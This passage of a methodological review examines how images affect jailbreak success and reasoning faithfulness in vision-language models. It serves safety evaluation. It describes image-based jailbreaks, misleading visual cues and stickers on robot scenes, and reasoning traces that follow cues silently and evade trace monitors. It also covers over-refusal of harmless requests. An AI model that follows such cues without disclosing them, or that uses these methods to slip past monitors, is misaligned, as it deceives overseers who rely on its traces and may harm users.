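Balasubramanian and colleagues nevertheless chose not to intervene on traces. One of their two reasons is that an edited trace is text the model would not normally have written. If a trace that discusses a sticker is paired with a photograph that has none, the model may detect the mismatch and treat the input as suspect, or it may behave erratically. Either way, the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The problem gets worse as the two images become less alike, which is another reason to use close twins.

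Their other reason is that a hidden variable may drive both the trace and the answer, while tests that edit the trace rely on the assumption that the trace alone determines the answer. The decomposition above includes a direct route, so it doesn't rely on that assumption. The objection does apply to studies that label traces as safe or unsafe and count how often each kind precedes a harmful answer. Two "unsafe" traces can differ greatly in how detailed and committed they are, and the image may affect those qualities too. Closed models raise a more basic difficulty because their developers often hide the trace or release only a summary, and researchers can't transplant a trace from a summary.

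A moved trace may also change a model's answer even if the reasoning in it has no effect. *Beyond What They Say* tested this with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 photographs with misleading cues. The model got 3 answers right with the trace it had written for each misleading photograph, and 30 right when the experimenters substituted the trace it had written for the clean version. It got 38 right when given only its answer to the clean version, with no reasoning, and 1 right when given the clean trace with the answer removed. The model could have been copying the conclusion. A decision to comply with a harmful request at the end of a trace could have the same effect, so an experiment on transmission should also test that decision on its own.

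### Judges and refusals

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how errors by a judge model distort an attack success rate. Let α be the true rate. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly labels harmful, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The expected result is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

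If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the harmful image, the measured effect of the image will only be smaller than the true effect. For example, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would turn a true effect of 40 points into 32. Error rates that differ between conditions are worse, because they can show an effect where none exists. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge might well make different errors on answers about pictures than on answers to plain text, for example because answers about pictures often start by describing the picture. Researchers should therefore check the judge against human labels in each condition separately.

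Adding a second judge is an easier check, though it misses errors that both judges share. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that the two judges agreed on 95.3% of answers and gave nearly identical shifts. Lou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their only judge.

Reasoning traces are harder to judge than answers. A trace may go through a dangerous plan to reject it, and a judge can agree with most human labels and still be unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava's judge had to detect whether a trace mentioned a hint. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

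Even modest labeling errors distort the decomposition. Suppose the judge in the invented example mislabels one trace in ten at random. A researcher who relies on the labels would attribute about 15 of the 40 points to the trace, instead of 28, and the rest to a direct effect. Moving the traces themselves avoids this problem because the calculation doesn't require trace labels.

Researchers also need to check that the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful requests from the political activities category of a published test set and found only one where complying would clearly break the policy in question. A model that answers the other nine may have done nothing wrong.

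An attack can also fail because the model didn't understand the picture. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) labels such answers "misunderstanding", separate from refusal and compliance. Most studies count them as failed attacks, which makes a model that is bad at interpreting images look safe. Azulay and colleagues suspect that weak visual reasoning caused some of their own failures. The label is hard to apply, though. All three of their judges agreed on 84% of answers, and the most common disagreement was over whether an answer showed misunderstanding or compliance. A useful check is to put harmless requests into the same visual format and see how many the model can carry out.

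Over-refusal can hide what an image does. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by borrowing two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve. Then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold c measures how much it takes to make the model refuse, and a lower c means more refusals of both kinds. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests as text and 96.8% with the blank image, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. The model had become worse at telling the two kinds apart, with d′ falling from 1.53 to about 1.19. An experimenter who tested only harmful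 requests would have concluded that the image had made the model safer.

Results for defenses can mislead in the same way. Yousaf and colleagues report that safety training with Lou and colleagues' data cut average attack success on LLaVA-CoT from 58.1% to 2.8%, while over-refusal rose from 30.7% to 71.7%. Because the model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, the drop in attack success is very weak evidence that it learned to recognise dangerous pictures.

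### Sample size and repeated tries

If an attack succeeds on 73 of 202 test items, the success rate is 36.1%, with a 95% margin of error of:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.361 \times 0.639}{202}} \approx 0.066$$

That is about 6.6 points either way. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate items, has a margin of about 9.4 points. The amplification contrast combines four rates, so its margin is about 13 points, and reducing it to 5 would take roughly 1,400 items in each condition. Using the same items in every condition usually narrows the margin, since some requests are easier than others whatever image comes with them. But many test sets contain variations on a few templates, which makes the real margin wider than the formula gives.

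Testing many models produces some findings by chance. With 22 settings and 95% intervals, about one setting would show a clear shift even if blank images had no effect. Zhang and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for this, and 16 of their 17 shifts remained clear.

The number of tries allowed per item can change a result more than any of this. Azulay and colleagues tried each attack five times and counted a success if any try worked. One of their image attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15.1% of items with a single try. If the tries were independent and every item had the same chance, the rate over five would be:

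$$1 - (1 - 0.151)^5 \approx 56\%$$

The measured rate was 40.9%, lower than it would be if the model were equally likely to refuse every request. The model refuses some requests nearly every time, and extra tries on those achieve little. Converting reliably between a best-of-five rate and a single-try rate therefore requires the results for each request.

Extra tries also widen the gap in success rates between image and text. The text version of the same attack succeeded on 4.4% of items with one try and 10.7% with five, so the image's advantage was about 11 points with one try and 30 with five. The five-try figure is more relevant to a malicious user, who can keep trying until something works, and the one-try figure to an outsider who plants an image on a web page and may get only one chance with each visitor.

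Comparing several tries in one condition with a single try in another is a mistake, and Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that do this. They also sent harmful requests with no attack to an older Llama model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though under a different judge. An image attack that gets many tries should have to beat the same request sent as many times without the image.

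## Experiments that plant visual cues and watch the reasoning

A researcher can test whether images steer reasoning without using dangerous requests, by asking an ordinary question with a known answer and putting a cue in the picture that points to a wrong one. The text asks for nothing harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse, and refusals can't distort the result. But a wrong answer to a harmless question is very different from a harmful answer, which limits what the test can show about harmful reasoning.

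### Outlines, hints and positions

Balasubramanian and colleagues took 100 questions from a published test of depth perception. Each question shows a photograph with boxes around two objects and asks which is closer to the camera. They added six cues unrelated to depth. Three were in the text: a hint naming an answer, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The other three were rough visual counterparts: a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and a swap of the objects' left and right positions.

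Every question came in a version where the cue helped and a version where it misled. Let a be the number of questions that a model gets right only when the cue helps, b the number it gets right only when the cue misleads, and N the total. The accuracy gap and the test of whether it could be chance are:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

They analysed traces only where the second quantity exceeded about 3.84, the usual 5% threshold. With 100 questions, an a of 12 and a b of 3 give a gap of 9 points and a test value of 5.4, which passes. An a of 20 and a b of 11 give the same gap but a test value of only 2.6, which does not pass. A model that changes its answer that often in both directions may just be erratic.

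The 12 models included six ordinary vision-language models, two that had learned to reason from worked examples, and four that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (QVQ, o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro). Significant gaps appeared in all three groups, though they were generally smaller in the reinforcement learning group. In some runs, the model first received 25 solved examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer. Many gaps were significant even without these examples, so the models were already sensitive to the cues.

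Balasubramanian and colleagues then measured how often models' traces mention the cue that changed the answer. They took the questions that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, and used a judge model to sort each trace by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or never mentioned it. For the eight models without reinforcement learning, almost no traces openly relied on the cue, even when the accuracy gap was large. Traces from the other four models did so much more often, but mainly for text cues. They mentioned a typed hint more often than a hint written on the picture, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. The real rates may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's trace and the Gemini traces are what the model wrote when asked to show its reasoning.

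Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to rely on, which would explain why they mention a hint but not a thick outline. People can admit to following a hint without embarrassment, but they wouldn't defend choosing an object because its outline was thicker.

Two further tests support this explanation over the simpler one that models don't mention what they see. In one, models had to identify the type of bird in a picture, and some pictures showed water birds on land or land birds on water. The mismatched backgrounds cut QVQ's accuracy from 96% to 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97% to 90%. The traces cited the background between 41% and 94% of the time, depending on the model, and the ordinary models did so about as often as the reasoning models. In the other test, models had to decide whether a celebrity's hair was blond, with gender as the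 misleading cue. No model cited gender as a reason more than 1% of the time, although many traces mentioned it. Both cues are visual, so that alone can't explain why a cue is left out of the trace. The hair test is weaker evidence, because its accuracy gaps were mostly small and the two groups of photographs may differ in other ways. Balasubramanian and colleagues also have no theory of why models mention some cues more than others.

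If the explanation is right, the cues that should least affect an answer are also the least likely to appear in a trace, which is a problem for anyone who monitors traces for signs of manipulation.

In some traces, the reasoning led to one answer and the model gave another. Balasubramanian and colleagues call these traces "inconsistent". In one, the model noted that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Inconsistent traces were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a monitor could treat inconsistency as a warning sign even when the trace never mentions a cue.

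When a trace is inconsistent because the reasoning stays correct and only the conclusion changes, the cue has hardly steered the reasoning. Visual cues produced fewer inconsistent traces than text cues did. A visual cue may change the model's description of the scene from the start, making the rest of the trace wrong but coherent. Or the model may settle on an answer because of the cue and then write a trace to match. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only in the first does the cue steer the model through its reasoning.

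### Naming a cue and following it anyway

*Beyond What They Say* tests whether a model that mentions a misleading cue also resists it. It uses scenes of coloured polygons and asks, for example, what colour the eight-sided one is. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 50 of 100 scenes correctly without cues, and the main comparison uses those 50. In one condition, marks on the image indicated a particular wrong option. In the other, a line of text indicated the same wrong option as well. The question and the correct answer stayed the same throughout.

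A targeted error occurs when the model chooses the endorsed wrong option. The error is silent if the explanation mentions none of the cues. With marks alone, the model made 44 targeted errors, 40 of them silent. With the text added, it made 49, and only 6 were silent. It followed the cues almost every time in this second condition, but it usually mentioned them. An evaluator who tracked only silent errors would have seen a drop from 80% to 12% and might have wrongly concluded that the model had become much safer.

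The mentions were also misleading about which cues the model had. Of the 49 explanations, 35 named only the text, 3 named only the marks, 5 named both and 6 named neither. So only 8 mentioned the marks, although marks alone had produced 44 errors. Someone reading the 35 that named only the text would find a plausible cause there and have no reason to look at the picture. The experimenters didn't test whether the model could identify the marks when asked, so it may not have recognized them as marks.

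The pattern varied a good deal between models. The second task in the table uses photographs in which the experimenters had recoloured an object.

| Task and model | Scenes | Targeted errors: marks only | Targeted errors: text added | Silent errors: marks only | Silent errors: text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 49 | 40 | 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
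| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 | 57 | 19 | 49 or 50 |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| Photographs, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 | 24 | 7 | 23 |

Adding text produced more targeted errors in every row, but silent errors fell in only three rows. The marks were much less effective on photographs than on polygons, and Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the four models, was mostly unaffected by them on both. A visual cue that works 88% of the time on one model and task can therefore fail completely on another.

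*Beyond What They Say* is cautious about what caused these changes, because adding the text strengthened the cue, repeated it in a second form and gave the model something easy to mention, all at once. The experimenters also chose their main comparison after the fact. When they corrected for all the comparisons they could have made, the rise from 44 to 49 was no longer clearly different from zero. The fall in silent errors is far too large to be explained by the choice of comparison, so the experiment still shows that silent errors can nearly disappear while the model keeps making the same mistakes.

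Two variations reduced silent errors but did not reliably reduce targeted errors. When the experimenters asked the model to set out its evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering, silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from 6 to none, but targeted errors stayed at 39. With the same request, targeted errors on 65 photographs rose from 83% to 95%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, targeted errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two. When a text cue came with a warning that it might be wrong, silent errors fell from 39 to 5, but targeted errors stayed at 43 out of 49.

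Within a single condition, models resisted a cue less when their explanations named it in 11 of 12 comparisons. This doesn't show that naming a cue lowers resistance, since a model that is about to follow a cue may be more likely to mention it. The trend is also fragile, because leaving out one model reversed it in half of the comparisons.

Small closed models from this year behaved just as unevenly. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna made 19 targeted errors in 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, without mentioning a cue in any of them, and none in 48 photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made 20 in 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 2 in 49 photographs but 19 in 21 of the questions about style and similarity. The groups are too small and the test conditions too different to rank the models, but the results show that some recent closed models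 also follow cues.

### What silence means

In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments on text-only models, an unmentioned hint could still do some of its work through the trace. They point out that a trace is a compressed account, and that leaving something out differs from giving a false account. To tell the two apart, they sampled many traces for each question. If n traces end in the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions it is:

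$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% at 16 traces for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was a set of black squares next to the suggested option, sampling more traces barely raised it for any of the three models. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, mentioned the squares more often as the number of traces grew, though less often than it mentioned the professor.

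The squares are the closest text equivalent of a mark on an image. Most of their influence generally passed through the trace, even though the trace never mentioned them. If visual marks work the same way, a mark may steer a trace that never mentions it, and reading more traces of the same input may not reveal the mark. Nobody has yet run this test with marks on images.

The models in *Beyond What They Say* were prompted to write out their reasoning, so the paper's results may not carry over to models trained to reason. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested two such trained models, the 8B and 32B "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, alongside two older Qwen models. They used geometry problems in which the whole question appears in the diagram, and kept only those that a model usually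 solved. They then added a hint pointing to a wrong answer and measured how much more often the model gave that answer over ten attempts.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also put the same hints in the image instead of the text. Most hints had about the same effect in either place. The exception was a hint that looked like debugging output and only implied which answer would score well. As typed text, it influenced most models in fewer than 10% of cases, but its effect was clearly larger in the image. To find out why, they wrote a second indirect version and a more explicit one. The indirect version again worked only in the image, while the explicit one worked in both places. They conclude that subtle hints may be more effective in an image. This conclusion rests on only two hints, so it does not yet establish an advantage for attackers.

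The reasoning models mentioned hints more often than the older models, which helped a monitor that had been told what to look for. A monitor without that information, which is rarely available in practice, did worse on them. In one trace, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking solved the problem correctly, checked the result, and then gave the answer that a typed hint had attributed to a professor. A monitor that had been told about the hint caught this. Another monitor, asked only whether the reasoning relied on the image, concluded that it did because nearly all of the long trace was about the diagram.

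### Circles around hazards

*SAVeS* moves from polygons to household robots, where a misjudgment could hurt someone. The experimenters took 67 instructions from Zhou and colleagues' work on situational safety, each paired with one scene in which it is safe and one in which it is dangerous. They drew coloured circles around objects and told the model to check for a safety risk before making a plan. A judge model recorded whether the model refused and whether it identified the actual hazard. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B:

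| Condition | Refused in dangerous scenes | Identified the actual hazard | Refused in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | 34.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Red circles, prompt mentions red circles | 73.1% | 28.4% | 38.8% |
| Red circles, prompt mentions no colour | 46.3% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| White circles | 41.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% |
| White circles, prompt mentions red circles | 26.9% | 6.0% | 10.4% |
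| Automated misleading circles | 83.6% | 0.0% | 80.6% |

Red circles doubled the refusal rate, although they did not change the danger in the scene. Part of the increase came from the prompt, since red circles with the standard prompt gave a rate of 53.7%. The circle's colour seems to matter as well as its location. In one dangerous scene, the model spotted a knife inside a microwave when the circle was red, but treated a white circle as a harmless annotation and went ahead. It is less certain how much the red circles increase refusals in safe scenes, because elsewhere *SAVeS* reports a rate of only 16.4% in those scenes for what looks like the same condition, with a similar rate in dangerous ones.

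White circles led to fewer refusals than red circles, which the experimenters describe as "cloaking" a hazard. But they led to slightly more refusals than no circles at all, so an attacker would gain nothing by adding them. Refusals fell below the unmarked level only when the circles were white and the prompt referred to red ones. The difference was 5 scenes out of 67, which could easily be chance, and an attacker would have to control the prompt as well as the picture.

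The last row of the table comes from an automated system that places misleading circles to make the model overlook real hazards and see false ones. The model saw so many false hazards that it refused in 80.6% of safe scenes, and it also refused much more often in the dangerous ones. With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, refusals reached 94.0% in safe scenes and 92.4% in dangerous ones. An attacker could therefore use the circles to stop a robot from working, but not as a jailbreak to make it do something dangerous, such as microwave a knife.

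However, the circles did influence the stated reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the real hazard in 10.4% of scenes without the misleading circles and in none with them. With the circles present, it refused for reasons unrelated to the danger.

*SAVeS* also tests a sticker much like the "microwave safe" one in the kitchen example. On 60 scenarios the experimenters created, a "SAFE" sticker lowered refusals in dangerous scenes from 65.0% to 58.3% for the smaller Qwen model (four scenes) and from 86.7% to 85.0% for the larger (one scene). A "DANGER" sticker had a much larger effect, raising refusals in safe scenes from 20.0% to 73.3% for the smaller model and from 23.3% to 91.7% for the larger. The prompt may explain some of this asymmetry, because the model was instructed to look for risks, and a warning fits that task better than a reassurance does.

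Patches of visual noise caused the clearest shift towards dangerous compliance, cutting the larger model's refusals from 86.7% to 65.0%. But noise has no meaning that could mislead the model's reasoning, and it may just have hidden the hazard. The scoring also counts it as a failure to refuse when a model can't make out the object.

The appendix covers four closed models from 2025 and uses circles meant to help them. The figures compare results on unmarked scenes with results on circled scenes where the prompt directs the model to the circles.

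| Model | Refused in dangerous scenes | Identified the actual hazard | Refused in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.2% → 74.6% | 44.8% → 70.1% | 10.4% → 17.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.3% → 80.6% | 26.9% → 53.7% | 23.9% → 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% → 61.2% | 9.0% → 10.4% | 20.9% → 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% → 83.6% | 47.8% → 76.1% | 14.9% → 13.4% |

The circles and prompt mostly helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash find the hazard. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more than twice as often but hardly ever for the right reason, so it seems to have become more cautious in general. *SAVeS* tested the misleading system only on Qwen models, so it doesn't show whether the system would affect a closed model.

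### From a wrong answer to a harmful one

These experiments give good evidence for a narrow form of steering, in which something in a picture can lead a model to a false conclusion and an explanation supporting it, when the question alone would have led to the right answer. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a purple polygon as red because of marks that did not change its colour.

A malicious user needs much more than these cues provide. A model could follow every cue in these tests and still refuse every harmful request. Models aren't trained to resist calling a purple polygon red, so the cue has no trained refusal to overcome. The cue also supplies the whole wrong answer, which the model only has to pick from a short list. Instructions for a crime may run to pages, and a circle or a thick outline contains none of that content.

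An outside attacker can cause harm just by getting a model to misjudge a scene. But a robot that overlooks a knife and starts the microwave hasn't reasoned towards harm. Its trace would describe a routine kitchen task, and a monitor that searched it for harmful intentions would find none. Such harm fits the general worry about images, but it isn't an example of images producing harmful reasoning.

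*SAVeS* comes closest to testing whether an outsider could cause such a misjudgment, and its results mostly showed excess caution. It also reports overall rates, which can hide changes that offset each other. If a cue makes a model carry out ten dangerous instructions it had refused and refuse five it had carried out, the number of refusals falls by only five. A better test would use the filter from *Beyond What They Say* to start with dangerous scenes in which the model refuses for the right reason. The experimenters would then add a reassuring cue and count how often the model carries out the instruction.

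That test would reveal little about Qwen3-VL-8B, which identified the actual hazard in only 7 of the 67 unmarked scenes, leaving few correct judgments for a cue to change. GPT-5 identified the hazard in 30 of those scenes and in 59 of the 60 scenarios that the experimenters made themselves, so a reassuring sticker would be most worth testing on the stronger closed models.

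## The same request given as an image and as text

A malicious user can type a harmful request or put part or all of it into a picture. If refusals learned from text carry over poorly to images, models should comply more often when the request is in a picture. In most comparisons on open models, they do. But for some models and some kinds of picture, compliance is higher with text, sometimes by 20 points or more.

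### Captions in place of pictures

For their caption experiment, Lou and colleagues took 1,680 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a test set that puts harmful content in pictures, and replaced the pictures with written descriptions. They tested four pairs of models, each with a base model and a reasoning model made from it. The last column is the attack success rate with the picture minus the rate with the caption, in percentage points.

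| Model | With picture | With caption | Effect of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 66.49% | 48.21% | +18.28 |
| R1-Onevision (reasoning) | 79.57% | 65.02% | +14.55 |
| InternVL2.5-8B (base) | 59.64% | 48.57% | +11.07 |
| MM-Eureka (reasoning) | 60.12% | 50.24% | +9.88 |
| Kimi-VL (base) | 47.74% | 57.56% | −9.82 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking (reasoning) | 61.49% | 55.71% | +5.78 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (base) | 38.45% | 58.52% | −20.07 |
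| LLaVA-CoT (reasoning) | 72.26% | 60.06% | +12.20 |

Pictures raised attack success in six of the eight models and lowered it in Kimi-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. The Llama result is probably not due to chance. On JailBreaKV, another test set, replacing the pictures with captions raised the same model's attack success from 5.71% to 44.29%. *SafeMT* (2025) also replaced the pictures in MM-SafetyBench with descriptions, and every model it tested became safer except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, a larger model from the same family.

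The table also allows a rough test of amplification. Subtracting each base model's picture effect from that of its reasoning model gives −3.7 points for the Qwen pair, −1.2 for InternVL, +15.6 for Kimi and +32.3 for Llama. With 1,680 requests per condition, the margin of error is a little under 5 points, so the two decreases could be chance, but the two increases are much too large to be. The signs are the same when the effects are measured in odds.

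The Kimi and Llama reasoning models are about as harmful as their base models when given captions, but 14 and 34 points more harmful when given pictures. So the base models, Kimi-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, were less harmful with pictures than with captions, and their reasoning versions had lost that extra safety. The loss helps an attacker, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes a picture's content more influential.

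There is also a simpler explanation for LLaVA-CoT. It doesn't enter its multimodal thinking mode without an image, so it presumably answered the captioned requests much as an ordinary Llama model would, which would explain why its result is within two points of its base model's. If so, the 32-point figure combines the effects of the picture and of switching on the reasoning. The Kimi pair is then the best evidence for amplification here, but JailBreaKV doesn't show the same effect. The same calculation on that test gives +1.1 points, with a margin of about 10 because it has only 280 items.

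### What a caption changes

When a caption leaves out the dangerous detail in a picture, the effect on the score depends on the test. On MM-SafetyBench, the omission makes the question vague, so the model may give a harmless answer, which makes the picture seem more effective at drawing out harmful answers than it was. On SIUO, a test set where the model must combine text and picture to see a risk, an omission would lower the safety score by hiding the danger from the model. Captions lowered Kimi-VL-Thinking's safety score on SIUO from 35.93% to 29.34%, but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 29.94% to 38.10%.

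A caption may also spell out details that the tested model would have missed in the image. This is likely here because the captioning model has 72 billion parameters and most of the tested models have 7 to 11 billion. The extra detail might trigger a refusal, or it might help a model carry out a request when the picture alone would have confused it. The second effect is one possible reason why captions made Llama 3.2 Vision more harmful.

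Removing an image may also affect a model's answers regardless of what the image shows. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding a blank image raised Kimi-VL's refusals of harmful requests from 72.5% to 86.1%, so its caution in Lou and colleagues' experiment may have little to do with what the pictures showed. A blank image also raised Kimi-VL-Thinking's refusals, from 71.0% to 89.2%, yet Lou and colleagues' pictures made that model comply more often. If the blank-image results carry over to Lou and colleagues' requests, correcting for them would make the amplification in the Kimi pair slightly larger.

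### A warning that works better on typed requests

Yousaf and colleagues avoided captions by giving the model the same harmful instruction as typed text in one condition and as writing inside a picture in the other. Before each request, they added a short warning that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. The experiment, part of their work on a safety-training method, used 100 requests from a published test set.

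| Model | Attack success, typed request | Attack success, request in picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

Without the warning, LLaVA-CoT complied with 55.6% of the typed requests and 70.1% of those in pictures. The warning therefore eliminated compliance with typed requests but reduced compliance with requests in pictures by only 18.6 points. Yousaf and colleagues don't report compliance without the warning for the other two models, so part of the gap between typed requests and those in pictures may have existed in those models before the warning was added.

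Half the pictured requests still succeeded on LLaVA-CoT, even though the warning states that the request is harmful, so the model doesn't have to work that out from the picture. Perhaps the warning seemed mistaken because the typed words that came with the picture looked harmless. Yousaf and colleagues tried five other warnings on LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision, including an instruction to treat words in a picture as if the user had typed them. The most effective warning for each model still left attack success at 25.2% for LLaVA-CoT and 22.9% for R1-OneVision. R1-OneVision's figure is slightly below the 25.3% for typed requests with the original warning. Choosing the best of five warnings makes the result look a little better than it should, but the wording of the warning seems to explain a good part of R1-OneVision's gap between pictured and typed requests.

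Each of the three gaps has another possible explanation. LLaVA-CoT answered the typed requests without its multimodal thinking mode, so its 51.5-point gap reflects the difference in mode as well as the difference between image and text. R1-OneVision's 13.9-point gap barely exceeds the margin of error, which is about 13 points with 100 requests in each condition.

MiMo-VL's gap of 19 points is clearly more than chance, but a blank image might produce one just as large. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a blank image cut MiMo-VL's refusals of harmful requests from 90.7% to 71.0% with reasoning on, a drop of 19.7 points. Their requests were different and came without a warning, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Sending the typed requests again with a blank image attached would show whether a blank image is enough to produce the gap.

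### Whole instructions as pictures

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* reports an average gain of 11.6 points across three open models of 32 to 38 billion parameters when harmful instructions are given as pictures. The gain varied widely by type of request. It averaged 19.7 points in the four categories that cover legal, financial, health and government matters, and 8.0 points in the other nine, including only 2.4 for illegal activity.

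The largest single gain was for government decisions on InternVL3-38B, where success rose from about 50% to 93%. A model that offers a legal opinion or health advice hasn't necessarily done anything dangerous, so the overall average probably overstates how much pictures help with the worst requests. Some plainly serious categories still showed substantial gains, including 15.5 points for physical harm.

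*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) kept the harmful request in typed text and varied the picture beside it. A harmful picture cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals from 90.7% to 76.9%. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the picture first, which is consistent with the picture reinforcing the text. But Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of the requests as text alone and between 88% and 99% with any picture, even a blank one.

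The paper concludes that refusal depends mainly on the typed request. Zhang and colleagues reject this, citing the large shifts that a blank image caused in their own tests. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, because most models can refuse most harmful text while a picture still changes the refusal rate by 10 or 20 points.

Another result in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* fits the idea that refusals learned from text depend on words. When the typed prompt was neutral and the harmful content was in the picture, models refused 61% to 100% of pictures containing harmful writing, but only 10% to 93% of harmful scenes without writing. A model that reads words in a picture may recover much of the caution it learned from text. If so, pictures of words are a fairly weak test of the generalisation hypothesis, and harmful scenes are a stronger one. But scenes are easier to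 misinterpret, so a lower refusal rate could mean that the model didn't recognise the harm.

### Matched attacks on newer models

Azulay and colleagues compared picture and text versions of four attacks on six models released in 2025 and 2026. Each cell gives attack success for the text version, then the picture version. An attack counts as successful if any permitted try worked. Attacks B and C share a text version.

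| Model | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% / 40.9% | 8.1% / 4.1% | 8.1% / 12.9% | 39.6% / 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% / 97.5% | 58.8% / 52.0% | 58.8% / 32.8% | 67.9% / 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 8.2% | 16.9% / 11.5% | 16.9% / 14.4% | 24.5% / 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% / 86.2% | 29.5% / 35.6% | 29.5% / 51.5% | 51.6% / 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% / 87.4% | 39.0% / 41.1% | 39.0% / 58.1% | 62.3% / 38.4% |
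| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% / 14.5% | 19.0% / 45.6% | 19.0% / 48.6% | no text result / 6.3% |

The picture version worked better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and the text version in 12. For attack D, text worked better on every model that had results for both. So neither form is stronger in general, but an attacker who can try both will use whichever works. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, they would use a picture for attack A and text for attack D.

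Whether the image or the text version works better can depend on the number of tries. With attack C on Claude Haiku 4.5, text did better on a single try (6.1% against 3.6%), but the image did better over five tries (12.9% against 8.1%).

### Misread pictures

Pictures quadrupled the success of one attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 and cut that of another by almost two thirds. The judges' labels for all attempts suggest a reason for the difference.

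| Attack and form | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| A, picture | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| D, text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| D, picture | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% |

In both attacks, Claude refused the picture version less often than the text version but misunderstood it more often. Claude refused the text version of attack A so often that the picture version still succeeded more often, even though Claude misunderstood more than a third of the picture attempts. Attack D was hard to understand even as text, and with pictures Claude misunderstood two thirds of the attempts, which left few that could succeed. Azulay and colleagues also found more misunderstanding with pictures on GPT-5.2 and both Qwen models, and they give this as the reason attack D works better as text.

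Misunderstanding may not account for the whole drop. Among the attempts that Claude did not misunderstand, full compliance with attack D still fell from 35% to 17%. The picture might have made the model more cautious, but the comparison has a selection problem. A model can refuse without understanding the picture, but it usually has to understand it to comply. Leaving out the misunderstood attempts therefore removes many possible successes and few refusals.

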